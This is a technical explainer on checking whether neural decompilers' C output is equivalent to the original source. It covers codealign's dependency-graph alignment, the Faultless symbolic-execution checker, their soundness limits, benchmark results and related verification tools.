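The tool codealign compares two C functions by matching their dependency graphs one instruction at a time. Dramko and colleagues built it for neural decompilation because most other equivalence checkers need code that compiles or runs. Decompiled code usually doesn't compile, since the functions and global variables it refers to are missing, and running parts of a malware sample to test them can be dangerous. Codealign only reads the two functions and outputs an alignment, a list of pairs of instructions, one from each function, that it has shown to compute the same value. It counts the functions as equivalent if they are perfectly aligned, meaning every instruction in each has a partner in the other.

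### From C code to lemmas

Codealign works without header files or libraries, so it has to guess what unknown names refer to. If the code calls an undeclared name, codealign treats the name as a function, and otherwise as a global variable. It then converts each function to SSA form, replaces copies of a variable with the original, and expands shorthand, so that `x++` becomes `x = x + 1`. The summing function R becomes seven instructions:

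```
s1 = φ(0, s2)
n1 = φ(n, n2)
t  = n1 > 0
loop t
s2 = s1 + n1
n2 = n1 - 1
return s1
```

The `loop` instruction decides whether the body runs. Variant A becomes the same seven instructions with different names.

Codealign uses the SSA code to generate lemmas, which are rules for concluding that two values are equal. If $v_j$ is a value in one function and $v_k$ a value in the other, the basic rule is

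$$\text{all dependencies of } v_j \text{ and } v_k \text{ match} \;\wedge\; \mathrm{operator}(v_j)=\mathrm{operator}(v_k) \;\Rightarrow\; v_j = v_k.$$

An instruction's dependencies are its operands and the branches that decide whether it runs. Branch outcomes must match too, so an instruction that runs when a condition is true cannot match one that runs when the condition is false. For a function call, the operator is the function's name.

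Codealign matches operands by position because `strcmp(a, b)` and `strcmp(b, a)` can give different results. It cannot match instructions that have different numbers of operands or controlling branches.

In practice, codealign splits each rule into smaller lemmas. If a pair of instructions has n dependencies, it generates n lemmas of the form

$$d_{i,j} = d_{i,k} \;\Rightarrow\; (v_j = v_k,\ \text{weight } 1/n),$$

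where $d_{i,j}$ is the i-th dependency of $v_j$. Each matching dependency adds 1/n to the pair's weight, and codealign accepts the pair when the weight reaches 1. For R and A, the lemmas need these matches:

| Pair of instructions | Dependencies that must match | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| φ for `s` and φ for `total` | the starting values, 0 and 0; the two additions | 1/2 |
| φ for `n` and φ for `count` | the starting values, `n` and `count`; the two subtractions | 1/2 |
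| the two comparisons | φ for `n` and φ for `count`; 0 and 0 | 1/2 |
| the two `loop` instructions | the two comparisons | 1 |
| the two additions | φ for `s` and φ for `total`; φ for `n` and φ for `count`; the two `loop` instructions | 1/3 |
| the two subtractions | φ for `n` and φ for `count`; 1 and 1; the two `loop` instructions | 1/3 |
| the two returns | φ for `s` and φ for `total` | 1 |

### The worklist and the treatment of loops

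Codealign starts by assuming that parameters in the same position are equal, identical constants are equal, and global variables with the same name are equal. It puts these facts in a queue, the worklist, and takes them out one at a time. For each fact, it looks up the lemmas that have this fact as their condition and adds each lemma's weight to the pair it supports. Any pair that reaches weight 1 becomes a new fact and joins the queue.

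The φ pair for `s` and `total` can't match until the two additions match, and the additions can't match until the φ pair does. Like the grouping method of Yang, Horwitz and Reps, codealign therefore needs a provisional assumption to get through the loop. It gives every φ pair at the start of a loop a temporary lemma, which is always true and stands in for the match that comes back from the end of the loop body. With this lemma, the φ pairs for R and A can collect a total weight of 3/2, and they reach 1 before codealign has looked at the loop body.

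The comparison of R and A runs as follows:

1. Each of the two φ pairs in the table gets 1/2 from its starting values and 1/2 from its temporary lemma, so both reach 1.
2. The φ pair for `n` and `count`, with the constant 0, completes the comparisons, which complete the `loop` instructions. The φ pair for `s` and `total` completes the returns.
3. The additions and the subtractions now have all three of their matches.
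4. The additions add a further 1/2 to the φ pair for `s` and `total`, and the subtractions do the same for `n` and `count`. Both φ pairs now have 3/2.
5. When the queue is empty, codealign withdraws the temporary lemmas. The φ pairs fall back to 1 and remain proved, so R and A are perfectly aligned.

These steps form a proof by induction from one iteration to the next. Codealign also tries pairing the φ for `s` with the φ for `count`, but this pair stays at the 1/2 it gets from its temporary lemma, because 0 does not match a parameter.

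The induction fails if A computes `count + total` instead of `total + count`. The additions can then match only if the φ for `s` matches the φ for `count` and the φ for `n` matches the φ for `total`. Neither pair can be proved, so the additions stay at 1/3. The φ pair for `s` and `total` has already reached 1 using its temporary lemma, so the returns have matched. When codealign withdraws the lemma, that φ pair drops to 1/2. Codealign then removes the pair and everything it proved from it, in this case the returns. The φ pair for `n` and `count`, the comparisons, the `loop` instructions and the subtractions survive because their proofs did not use `s`.

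The rewritten function is still equivalent to R, since addition gives the same result in either order, so this is a false reject.

### Where the comparison stops on B and C

Codealign matches none of the instructions in variant C, which multiplies n by n + 1 and then halves the product. Of C's four instructions (an addition, a multiplication, a division and a return), only the addition and the return have a counterpart in R with the same operator. Codealign cannot match the additions because R's is controlled by a loop and C's runs unconditionally. The returns would match if R's φ for `s` equalled C's quotient, but a φ and a division have different operators. None of the starting facts triggers a lemma, and the run ends when the queue is empty.

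Variant B, the correct formula, also produces an empty alignment with R. Its two returns depend on the `if` that tests whether n is even, while R's return depends on no branch. Its two additions have the same number of dependencies as R's, but they run under an `if` where R's runs under a `loop`, and their operands don't match R's either. The output is therefore the same as for C, although B is equivalent to R and C is not.

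Dramko and colleagues accept this because they expect a prediction to use the original algorithm. But compilers sometimes change the algorithm, as Clang did in Godbolt's example when it replaced a loop with a formula. If a neural decompiler works from that machine code and faithfully writes out the formula, codealign will reject the result.

### Avoiding a search for matching graphs

Codealign avoids a general search for matching graphs because the operators and the order of the operands leave very few candidates. R and A have seven instructions each, so there are 49 possible pairs, but only nine share an operator. Within each pair, an operand can only match the operand in the same position. Codealign stores the lemmas in a hash table indexed by their conditions, so a single lookup finds the ones that a new fact satisfies.

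The branches that control an instruction have no such natural order. In the small language of the 1988 theorem, each statement depends directly on at most one condition, but a C statement can depend on several:

```c
if (a) { if (b) return 0; }
x = f();
```

The call to `f` happens if `a` is false, or if `a` is true and `b` is false, so it depends on both tests. If two instructions each depend on n branches, there are n² pairs of branches to compare. Dramko and colleagues reduce these to n by putting the branches in a fixed order. If one branch decides whether another runs, and not the other way round, it comes first, so the test of `a` comes before the test of `b`. Otherwise, the order comes from a depth-first walk through the function. They prove that whenever two branches of one function match two branches of another, the order is the same in both functions, so comparing the branches in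 order loses no matches.

### Where soundness fails on C

The argument that codealign is sound starts from how it matches instructions. It matches an instruction only if all its dependencies are matched, so the matched parts of the two functions have isomorphic dependency graphs. By the theorem of Yang, Horwitz and Reps, the functions are then equivalent, but that theorem does not cover most of C. Dramko and colleagues prove that their ordering of branches is valid. They don't prove a new soundness theorem for C, but they list the features of C for which the guarantee fails.

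Codealign can miss differences in the order of side effects. If one function runs `printf("A"); printf("B");` and the other runs the same calls in the opposite order, codealign matches the identical calls and finds the functions perfectly aligned, although one prints "AB" and the other "BA". Adding edges between calls would fix this but, as with *Faultless*, would cause too many false rejects. The problem does not arise when the result of one call decides whether the next one runs, because the graph already contains that dependence.

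Codealign can also miss a repeated call. According to squaresLab's documentation page, *codealign*, an instruction may align with several others unless the user turns on injective mode. Without that mode, a function that prints "A" twice would align perfectly with one that prints it once.

Codealign ignores the types of variables. Suppose A declares `total` as an unsigned 8-bit integer. The SSA form doesn't change, so codealign still finds A perfectly aligned with R, but `total` now wraps round at 256 and A(100) returns 186 instead of 5,050. Dramko and colleagues expect this to have little practical effect, because different types usually call for different operations. That is true of a string and a number, but integers of different widths use the same operations. In the *Idioms* experiments, Dramko and colleagues added a separate check outside codealign that also requires the types of matched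 variables to agree.

**Data that changes between two reads.** Codealign does not record whether a read from memory comes before or after a write:

```c
int f(int *p) { int old = p[0]; p[0] = 5; return old; }
int g(int *p) { p[0] = 5; return p[0]; }
```

Both functions read `p[0]`, write 5 to it and return the value they read. Under codealign's rules, the reads, the writes and the returns all match because each pair has the same operands. But `f` returns the old value and `g` returns 5. This is the memory problem that limits the theorem, and it matters more than swapped print statements because it can change a function's return value.

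Two optional modes are also unsound. One ignores control dependencies, so an instruction inside an `if` can match one outside it. The other, partial-loop mode, keeps the temporary assumptions about loops instead of testing them, which helps users find the cause of a mismatch.

Codealign also cannot handle functions that use `goto` or contain a loop with more than one entry point. It failed on 2 to 3% of the neural decompilers' predictions that Dramko and colleagues gave it.

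### Comparison with symbolic execution

To find out how often these gaps matter, Dramko and colleagues compared codealign's matches with matches found using symbolic execution. This method runs a program on variables that stand for any input, so each result is a formula. They modified Klee, a symbolic execution tool, to record the formulas each instruction produced, and used an SMT solver to check which instructions in two functions had equal formulas.

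Dramko and colleagues drew 1,100 pairs of functions from POJ-104, a collection of answers to programming exercises. Of these, 500 were different answers to the same exercise, 500 were copies of the same answer, and 100 were answers to different exercises. Codealign ignores textual similarity, so it had to use the graphs to prove that even identical copies were equivalent.

The comparison succeeded for 737 pairs. Most failures came from symbolic execution. For example, 144 pairs produced formulas for fewer than five instructions, 69 produced more than 200 megabytes of formulas, and 23 timed out after two hours. Codealign crashed on one pair.

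Precision is the share of codealign's matches that symbolic execution also found to be equal:

| Pairs of functions | Precision |
|---|---|
| the same answer twice | 99.9% |
| different answers to the same exercise | 95.9% |
| answers to different exercises | 100.0% |

The middle row is the most informative, because those functions are similar enough to have many matches and different enough for some of the matches to be wrong. About one match in 24 lacked confirmation there. The errors were concentrated in a few functions, with false positives in only 12 of the 737 cases:

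- In six, the functions used different integer types, such as `int` and `long`. The values were equal, but Klee represents them with different numbers of bits and so treats them as different.
- In five, the code changed a data structure between two reads, and codealign treated the reads as the same.
- In one, codealign matched two different pieces of uninitialised memory, because it treats all such memory as one constant.

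If the type mismatches are harmless, as Dramko and colleagues judged, real errors affected six of the 737 cases, or 0.8%. The true rate could be higher, because the symbolic execution used as a reference was too lenient and may have accepted some of codealign's wrong matches. It stopped after 10,000 recorded values, and when one instruction ran more often than another, it required only that each value from the less frequent instruction equal some value from the other.

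The experiment could not measure recall, the share of truly equal instructions that codealign finds, because symbolic execution also matches unrelated values that are equal by chance. It uses formulas only for values that depend on the input and ordinary numbers for the rest, so a loop counter may happen to equal the return value of `printf`, which is the number of characters printed. These matches were so common that a recall figure would mostly have counted codealign's failure to reproduce them. The experiment therefore supports codealign's soundness but does not estimate how many correct programs it rejects.

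Precision for single instructions is also not the same as precision for whole functions, since a function counts as equivalent only if all its instructions match. Some evidence on whole functions comes from Dramko and colleagues' later tests of *Faultless*, in which only one of the 368 ExeBench predictions that codealign accepted failed the unit tests.

### Speed

Dramko and colleagues measured codealign's speed by comparing each of 1,176 functions from GNU Coreutils, the standard command-line tools of Linux systems, with itself. This is the slowest case, because unrelated functions share few lemmas and the queue soon empties. Codealign, which is written entirely in Python, took under a second per function on a single processor core, even for functions hundreds of lines long. Earlier tools for checking compiler optimisations took tens to hundreds of seconds on functions of fewer than two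 dozen lines, though they ran on different hardware and performed a different task. At this speed, codealign can check thousands of predictions in about an hour or less.

### What partial alignments add

An alignment can also show where two functions differ, which a yes-or-no verdict cannot. Dramko and colleagues give the example of `write_response`, a function that sends a message through the system call `write`. A call to `write` may send only part of a message, so the function keeps calling it until nothing is left. In slightly simplified form, the original does this:

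```c
int sent = 0, retval;
while (sent < len) {
    retval = write(fd, response + sent, len - sent);
    if (retval <= 0) return 0;
    sent = sent + retval;
}
return 1;
```

A neural decompiler built on the language model CodeT5 predicted this instead:

```c
int i = 0;
while (i < len) {
    i = write(fd, buf + i, len - i);
    if (i <= 0) return 0;
    i = i + len;
}
return 1;
```

The prediction uses `i` both for the number of bytes sent so far and for the result of the latest `write` call. After one successful call, `i` is larger than `len`, so the loop ends and the function returns 1 for success. If `write` sent only half of the message, the other half is never sent. A test that writes a short message to an ordinary file would almost certainly miss this, because `write` normally sends such a message in one call.

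Codealign rejects the prediction, but in its normal mode the alignment gives no hint of the cause. The induction fails, and codealign removes every match inside the loop, which is nearly the whole function. In partial-loop mode, the matches remain:

| Original | Prediction | Match |
|---|---|---|
| `sent < len` | `i < len` | yes |
| `response + sent` | `buf + i` | yes |
| `len - sent` | `len - i` | yes |
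| `write(...)` | `write(...)` | yes |
| `retval <= 0` | `i <= 0` | yes |
| `sent + retval` | `i + len` | no |

The full printout in squaresLab's documentation also shows matches for the φ instructions, the `loop`, the `if` and both returns, which leaves one unmatched addition in each function. These matches hold for the first pass through the loop, and the functions diverge at the unmatched additions.

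In the longer journal version of the paper, Dramko and colleagues give a similar example from real malware, a function from the Mirai botnet, whose source code is public. The function strips the spaces from both ends of a command. One model's version used `i` for both the start of the text and the loop counter, so it computed `i - i` where the original computed `i - begin`. The alignment failed only at those subtractions and the instructions that depended on them. Another model's version aligned perfectly.

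Scores based on textual similarity can rank such cases in the wrong order. CodeBERTScore, which uses a language model to measure how similar two pieces of code are, gives the faulty `write_response` 0.860 but gives only 0.848 to two versions of a short `main` function that differ in whether they declare unused parameters. Codealign rejects the first pair and perfectly aligns the second.

An alignment also lets an evaluator grade variable names. When two matched instructions store their results in variables, those variables play the same role, so their names can be compared. In `write_response`, `fd` and `len` are exactly right, `buf` is vaguer than `response`, and `i` is a poor name for `retval`.

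The average share of matched instructions is harder to interpret, because in normal mode one wrong addition in a loop can remove the matches for everything else in the loop, as it did in `write_response`. On code compiled without optimisation, a decompiler based on the model CodeT5+ produced perfectly aligned functions 17.0% of the time, and an average of 28.2% of instructions matched. The perfect cases account for 17.0 points of that average, so the remaining predictions matched on only about 13% of their instructions, though the share of their code that was wrong may be below 87%.

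## Symbolic execution as a less brittle check

Codealign rejects a prediction that computes `2 * x` where the original computes `x + x`, because it compares operations rather than their results. In September 2026, Dramko and colleagues described a second checker, Faultless, that can accept such rewrites. It works out a formula for every value that a function returns, stores or passes to another function, and uses an SMT solver to check whether the two functions' formulas can ever differ.

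Faultless represents the input by a symbol p, so `x + x` becomes the formula p + p and `2 * x` becomes 2p. The solver then searches for a value of p that makes the two formulas differ. No such value exists, so the results are equal.

Like codealign, Faultless analyses two C functions without compiling or running them, and it does not need the code of the functions they call. It needs the definitions of the types they use, though. From these it can determine, for example, that the field `data` starts 8 bytes into a structure, so `h->data` in the source and `*(a1 + 8)` in decompiled code refer to the same place. Codealign lacks this information, so it treats the addition in the decompiled code as a difference.

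Dramko and colleagues designed Faultless for evaluation and validation. In evaluation, it compares a model's prediction with the original source. In validation, an analyst has no source, so Faultless compares the prediction with the output of a conventional decompiler, which is hard to read but more reliable.

### Merging paths

Symbolic execution tools such as Klee usually follow each path through a function separately. A function with 20 `if` statements in a row can have 2²⁰ paths, or about a million. Faultless instead executes each block of code once, after all the blocks that lead to it, and merges the results where paths meet. For variant B, which halves whichever of n and n + 1 is even, merging gives a single formula:

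$$B(p)=\begin{cases}(p/2)\,(p+1) & \text{if } p \bmod 2 = 0\\ p\,(p/2+1) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a candidate tests `n % 2 != 0` instead and swaps the two return statements. Codealign rejects it because `==` and `!=` are different operators. The merged formula has the same value for every p, so Faultless can accept it.

Comparing formulas can also reveal errors that random tests almost never catch. Variant E, for example, differs from B only at the input 123,456,789. If E contains B's code directly instead of calling it, that number appears in E's formula, and the solver can find the difference by trying it.

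### One pass through each loop

Merging does not help with a loop that may run any number of times. Faultless therefore executes the loop body once, on symbols that stand for the values at the start of an arbitrary iteration. Only variables with a φ instruction at the start of the loop in SSA form need such symbols.

In the summing function R, two variables change. Faultless replaces them with symbols $\varphi_s$ and $\varphi_n$ and records the following:

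| Point in R | `s` | `n` |
|---|---|---|
| before the loop | 0 | p |
| start of an iteration | $\varphi_s$ | $\varphi_n$ |
| end of that iteration | $\varphi_s + \varphi_n$ | $\varphi_n - 1$ |
| after the loop | $\hat\varphi_s$ | $\hat\varphi_n$ |

The loop continues when $\varphi_n > 0$. The symbols with hats stand for the final values, which need their own symbols because $\varphi_s$ represents a different number in each iteration. R returns $\hat\varphi_s$.

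Faultless matches R with variant A using the same kind of induction as codealign. It provisionally represents the two totals with one symbol and the two counters with another, then checks that an iteration keeps each pair equal and that both loops continue under the same condition.

Faultless and Codealign check the iteration differently. If A computes `count + total` instead of `total + count`, Codealign rejects it. Faultless uses the solver to look for values where $\varphi_s + \varphi_n \neq \varphi_n + \varphi_s$, finds none, and accepts A.

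Faultless still cannot match R with B. R returns $\hat\varphi_s$, while B returns a formula that contains only p. B has no loop, so it has no symbol to pair with $\hat\varphi_s$. As far as the solver is concerned, $\hat\varphi_s$ could be any number. A proof would need a fact that holds at the start of every iteration:

$$s = \frac{p(p+1) - n(n+1)}{2}.$$

Before the loop, n = p and s = 0, so the equation holds. Each iteration preserves it, and at the end n = 0, so s = p(p+1)/2. Faultless infers some simple facts of this kind, called loop invariants, for variables whose change in one iteration does not depend on their own value. In the dataset that Dramko and colleagues used, it found at least one for 71.5% of the variables that change in loops. But it accepts a value computed by a loop only if it can match that loop's variables with those of a loop in the other function, so it rejects B,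 as it does the faulty variant C.

The same restriction is a problem when a compiler rearranges loops, for example by doing the work of two iterations in one. Faultless then cannot validate a prediction that restores the original loop, because the decompiled code still has the rearranged one. Dramko and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to keep the loop structure of the decompiled code. On optimised code, the share of its predictions that Faultless could validate rose from 72.8% to 78.1%. The gain is modest partly because the functions are short, with a median of 14.2 lines, and many have one loop or none.

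### Memory as a history of writes

Codealign cannot distinguish a memory read that comes before a write from one that comes after it. It therefore accepts the earlier functions `f` and `g` as equivalent, although `f` returns the value that `p[0]` held before a write of 5 and `g` returns 5.

Faultless keeps a history of the writes made through each pointer. In `f`, that history is empty when `p[0]` is read, so the read returns a new symbol for the value `p[0]` held when the function was called. In `g`, the most recent write supplies the value 5. The solver can find an initial value other than 5, so Faultless rejects the pair.

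Reads are harder when the position is unknown, as in this example, which simplifies one from the paper:

```c
void h(int *a, int x) {
    a[1] = 15;
    a[2] = 25;
    if (x == 1 || x == 2) foo(a[x]);
    else bar(a[x]);
}
```

Each entry in the history contains the position written, the value and the condition under which the write happens. To read `a[x]`, Faultless goes backwards through the entries and puts two questions to the solver for each one. Let $\kappa_r$ and $\kappa_w$ be the positions of the read and the write, and $\pi$ and $\omega$ the conditions under which they happen. The write overlaps the read if some input satisfies

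$$(\kappa_r = \kappa_w) \wedge \pi \wedge \omega,$$

so the read might return the written value. The write covers the read if every input satisfies

$$\pi \Rightarrow (\omega \wedge \kappa_r = \kappa_w),$$

so the read must return it. Inside loops, the second formula also has to allow for the many values that one loop symbol represents.

For the call to `foo`, x is 1 or 2. The write to `a[2]` overlaps the read but does not cover it, because x may be 1. Faultless keeps 25 as the value for x = 2, then checks the older write for the remaining case, x = 1. That write covers the read, so the argument of `foo` is 25 if x = 2 and 15 otherwise. For the call to `bar`, neither write overlaps the read, so the argument is the value that `a[x]` had on entry.

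### Matching calls and loop variables

Faultless also represents the result of each call by a new symbol, because it does not have the called function's code. Before it can compare two formulas, Faultless must establish which symbols in one function correspond to which in the other. Parameters correspond by position. Faultless has to prove the other correspondences, in an order it takes from a synchronization graph. The graph's nodes are the calls and loop variables, and its edges show the dependencies between them.

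The paper illustrates this with a function that rescales a 3 × 3 matrix:

```c
void scale_cell(double c[3][3], double s) {
    if (s < 0)
        s = pow(-s / cell_volume(c), 1.0/3);
    for (int i = 0; i < 3; ++i)
        real_prod(c[i], s);
}
```

In decompiled code, `cell_volume`, `pow` and `real_prod` might be called `func7`, `func3` and `func4`. The comparison then runs as follows:

1. `cell_volume` and `func7` depend only on parameters. They receive the same argument and both run when s < 0, so Faultless records their results as the same symbol.
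2. The arguments of `pow` and `func3` contain those results. With the match from the first step, the solver can prove the arguments equal, so these two calls match as well.
3. The two loop counters start at 0, increase by 1 and have the same limit, so they match by induction.
4. `real_prod` and `func4` depend on both the counter and the result of `pow`. Faultless can now match them.

Every call in one function needs a partner in the other, with equal arguments, equal memory behind any pointer arguments, and the same conditions for running. The names of the called functions may differ as long as the mapping is consistent, so `func4` cannot stand for `real_prod` in one place and `printf` in another. Faultless also compares the return values, the memory that a caller can reach and the contents of global variables.

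Global variables have no fixed order that could be used to pair them. If two formulas differ only in which global variable they contain, Faultless assumes the two are the same variable. It drops the assumption if they hold different values when the functions end.

### Results on pairs that are equivalent by construction

Dramko and colleagues' earlier experiment with Klee could not measure how many correct programs codealign rejects. To measure this for both tools, they needed pairs of functions known to be equivalent. They compiled C functions from Realtype, a dataset they had built for *Idioms*, and decompiled them with Hex-Rays, a conventional decompiler. Each original is equivalent to its decompiled version, however different the two look, unless Hex-Rays made a mistake.

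Compilers offer several optimisation levels, from O0, which does little more than translate the code, to O3, which rearranges it most. Codealign's figures are for dependency-based equivalence, which requires every instruction to have a counterpart.

| Level | Pairs | Faultless proved | Faultless crashed | Codealign proved | Codealign crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O0 | 1,565 | 51.4% | 16.9% | 4.4% | 14.2% |
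| O1 | 1,471 | 45.1% | 21.5% | 4.4% | 14.1% |
| O2 | 1,390 | 43.1% | 19.9% | 5.0% | 16.3% |
| O3 | 1,301 | 44.7% | 17.6% | 5.4% | 17.1% |

A version of the codealign check that accepts consistently renamed functions did slightly better, with 7.0% at O0. The comparison is somewhat unfair to codealign, which was built to compare predictions with original source. Decompiled code made it crash about five times as often as in its own paper. But an analyst who wants to validate a prediction has only decompiled code to compare it with, and codealign is almost useless for that comparison.

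Faultless's score needs two adjustments, in opposite directions. Dramko and colleagues removed functions with features that the tool does not support, such as `goto`, unions, enumerations and inline assembly. This reduced the test set from 2,229 functions to 1,565, so Faultless proved 36% of the full set at O0. Crashes lower the score but are not evidence about the method. Faultless proved 62% of the 1,300 pairs at O0 for which it returned a verdict. Thirty-six crashes happened because the tool could not determine which of several memory blocks a pointer referred to.

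They also read through 30 of the rejected pairs to see why Faultless had failed:

| Cause | Pairs |
|---|---|
| bugs in the part of Faultless that translates C | 5 |
| mistakes in handling different versions of `printf` | 3 |
| problems in the dataset | 7 |
| static variables, which Faultless does not support | 2 |
| the decompiler's output was wrong | 4 |
| limits of the method | 9 |

In four cases, Faultless correctly rejected the pair and the assumption behind the experiment was wrong. Thirty pairs are a small sample, but if the same proportions hold for all 495 rejections at O0, about 66 were correct and about 150 were caused by limits of the method itself. Ordinary debugging should fix much of the rest.

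Faultless can wrongly reject a pair of functions that store the same bytes as different types. In one example, the original function stores the string "aby" in a character array, and the decompiled version stores the integer 7,955,041. Both put the same four bytes in memory, but Faultless treats the string as four values and the integer as one, so it rejects the pair.

Another failure involves dependencies that pass through memory. Suppose a function stores the result of `my_alloc` in a structure, reads it back and calls `exit` if it is zero. The synchronization graph has no edge from `my_alloc` to `exit`, because the value went through memory. Faultless then tries to match the two calls to `exit` without using the match between `my_alloc` and its decompiled counterpart, and fails.

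Faultless is fast enough to use interactively. It reached a verdict in under one second for 90.1% of the Realtype functions and in under two seconds for 96.7%, not counting crashes. The solver takes most of the time. If each function makes n independent calls, Faultless may have to compare n² pairs of calls, and a large array passed by value can require a separate read for every element.

### How a sound tool accepts wrong code

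A soundness argument applies to a model of a program, so a correct proof can still lead to a false accept when the model differs from what the C code does. Faultless's model differs from C in some ways that Dramko and colleagues chose, some that are necessary because the surrounding code is unavailable, and some that they have not yet fixed.

To allow for decompilers, Faultless ignores the order of side effects. It also has optional settings to ignore extra arguments, and to skip the return value when only one of the two functions returns something, because decompilers often get these details wrong.

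In their experiments, Dramko and colleagues also set Faultless to treat integers as unlimited in size unless one of the functions contained a bitwise operation, such as a shift, which mathematical integers do not have. With unlimited integers, the formula in variant C, which multiplies before dividing, is equal to B's. If C halved the product with `>> 1` instead of `/ 2`, Faultless would switch to fixed-width integers, and the solver could find that the two functions differ at 65,536.

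Other differences arise because Faultless does not have the code of the called functions. By default, it assumes that a call does not change memory, except when the call appears to initialise a local variable. So it should accept this pair:

```c
int f(int *p) { int old = p[0]; reset(p); return old; }
int g(int *p) { reset(p); return p[0]; }
```

If `reset` sets `p[0]` to 0, `g` always returns 0 and `f` does not. Faultless has an option to assume that calls may change what their arguments point to, but it is off by default because most functions don't do this and the stricter assumption disrupts the comparison.

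The check can also miss differences in how many times a call is repeated, as codealign can in its normal mode. Each call only has to match at least one call in the other function, so a function that prints "A" twice matches one that prints it once.

Finally, Dramko and colleagues list three errors in the current implementation, all of which they consider fixable:

**Linked lists written in loops.** Consider a function that sets every element of a list to 0:

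```c
while (n) { n->val = 0; n = n->next; }
```

Faultless accepts the function as equivalent to one that sets every element to 1. Inside the loop, `n` is a loop symbol, and Faultless records the write in that symbol's history. At the end, it compares the memory reachable from the original parameter, whose history is empty in both functions. For the same reason, Faultless should miss errors in loops that fill an array by advancing a pointer, as in `*p++ = 0`.

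Two functions each build a two-element linked list and return a pointer to the first element. One stores 0 in the second element and the other stores −1. Faultless compares the contents of the first element but does not follow its pointer to the second, so it accepts the two functions as equivalent.

The loop `while (*x > 0) *x = *x - 3;` updates a fixed heap cell and turns 9 into 0. Because the changing value is in memory and not in a variable, SSA form has no φ instruction for it, and Faultless performs no induction. It effectively treats the loop as an `if` statement, which would turn 9 into 6.

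Dramko and colleagues compared Faultless with ExeBench's unit tests and found five predictions that Faultless had wrongly accepted, fewer than 1% of all those it accepted. Four involved writes to memory through a loop variable, and one involved a fixed heap cell. This comparison misses any false accept that also passes the tests, and few ExeBench functions use structures, so the rate may be higher for code that relies heavily on pointers.

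Bugs in a checker can also cause false accepts. Ramos and Engler, in *Practical, low-effort equivalence verification of real code*, describe an easy way to look for bugs by comparing each function with an identical copy of itself. Their checker, UC-KLEE, reported differences for 12 of the 622 functions compared in this way, and such errors had led them to redesign how it tracks pointers. But a tool that accepts every pair would pass this test, so finding false accepts also requires pairs that are known to differ.

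### What other checkers give up

Tools for comparing compiled programs face the same difficulty with loops, and their developers have made different sacrifices to deal with it.

*Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that checks the optimisations of LLVM, the compiler framework on which Clang is built, by comparing a function before and after each one. The tool copies out each loop up to a fixed number of times and ignores inputs that would need more iterations. With a bound of 64, it would examine R only on inputs up to about 64, where C is correct, so it would find nothing wrong with C. Godlin and Strichman call equivalence up to such a bound k-equivalence. Raising the bound covers more inputs but makes the solver run out of time or memory more often.

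The bound suits Alive2's purpose, which is to find compiler bugs without false alarms. Lopes and colleagues ran it on LLVM's own unit tests and reported 47 bugs, 28 of which developers had fixed by publication. Alive2 is less good at confirming that code is correct. Compiling the database SQLite gave them about 12,200 before-and-after pairs in which the optimiser had changed a function, and the same function could appear in several pairs. Alive2 verified 2,314 of these pairs and found errors in 38, while 2,102 timed out and 7,543 involved features it did not support. It can also be too slow at checking fixed-width arithmetic, even without loops. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected 30 valid loop-free optimisations of this kind, of which Alive2 verified 20.

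Alive2 also checks for refinement instead of equivalence, meaning that the new code may do only things that the old code was allowed to do. For example, an optimiser may replace `x + x` with `2 * x`, but not the other way round. If `x` is LLVM's `undef` value, which represents uninitialised memory, it may be a different number each time the program reads it, so `x + x` can be odd while `2 * x` cannot.

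UC-KLEE uses under-constrained symbolic execution. Like Faultless, it starts from arbitrary inputs, but it follows each path separately and creates objects in memory only when the code first uses them. It can show that a loop is equivalent to loop-free code if the loop is short. For example, UC-KLEE verified two versions of `ffs`, which finds the lowest bit set to 1 in a 32-bit integer, after 33 paths and 6.8 seconds. One version checks the bits one by one in a loop, and the other uses a fixed series of tests. The same method could not finish on R and B, because R would need a separate path for each of its four billion possible inputs.

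In a comparison of 143 functions from two versions of the C standard library, UC-KLEE verified 66 as equivalent, up to a fixed input size, and found differences in 57. At least seven of the differences were real bugs. For instance, `remove` in one library failed on directories, which it is supposed to delete. Many of the other differences may not have been bugs. UC-KLEE doesn't know the functions' preconditions, so it tries inputs that no caller would supply, which Ramos and Engler (2015) list as a cause of false positives. Faultless also allows every input, so it may reject two correct binary searches because they behave differently on an unsorted array.

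**Exact integers.** *Relational Program Reasoning Using Compiler IR* (Kiefer, Klebanov and Ulbrich) describes LLRêve, which automatically searches for a relation that holds between two loops at matching points. For example, in two versions of `memchr`, which searches a block of memory for a character, the second version's counter is always one higher than the first's. Faultless could not match these counters because it requires matched loop variables to be equal. LLRêve expresses the conditions on the unknown relation as Horn clauses, a restricted form of logical implication, and passes them to a solver. If the solver finds a relation that satisfies them all, the functions are equivalent.

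LLRêve also allows one loop to run more often than the other. It proved 18 pairs of C library functions equivalent. The slowest took 48 seconds with one solver, and another solver timed out on one pair. But LLRêve treats integers as unlimited in size, does not handle floating-point numbers or general bit operations, and assumes that both programs terminate. The user must also mark matching points in the loops by hand. Even LLRêve could not prove B equivalent to R, because it requires both programs to pass through the same marked points and B has no loop to mark.

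*Automatically Checking Semantic Equivalence between Versions of Large-Scale C Projects*, by Malík and Vojnar, presents DiffKemp, a tool for checking new versions of the Linux kernel, which has millions of lines of code. DiffKemp simplifies both versions of a function and compares them instruction by instruction. When instructions differ, it checks whether the difference fits one of a few known harmless patterns, such as a reversed condition with its branches swapped, or code moved into a separate function. It can compare thousands of functions in minutes but cannot confirm that a heavily rewritten function still behaves the same.

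This sacrifice does little harm on the kernel. The patterns fully accounted for the changes in about 13% of the functions that Malík and Vojnar studied, and 99% of the remaining changes altered behaviour. A neural decompiler rewrites every function, so a fixed list of patterns would probably miss far more correct predictions. The patterns can also cause false accepts. DiffKemp compares named constants by name, because inserting a new name into a list often changes the values of the others. Malík and Vojnar acknowledge that if a program compares such a constant with a literal number, its behaviour could change without DiffKemp reporting a difference.

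## Equivalence proofs checked by machine

Faultless and the other checkers described so far search for evidence of equivalence and judge it in one run. Alternatively, a person or a language model can search for a proof by any method, and a separate, small program then accepts or rejects it. The search does not need to be reliable, because the program rejects bad proofs.

Lean is a widely used proof assistant. As *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) explains, the user states a theorem in a formal language and writes commands that build a proof of it. Lean turns these commands into a single object, the proof term, and a small part of Lean, the kernel, checks that the term follows the rules of logic. If the kernel is correct, a bug elsewhere in Lean can make a proof fail but cannot cause an invalid proof to be accepted.

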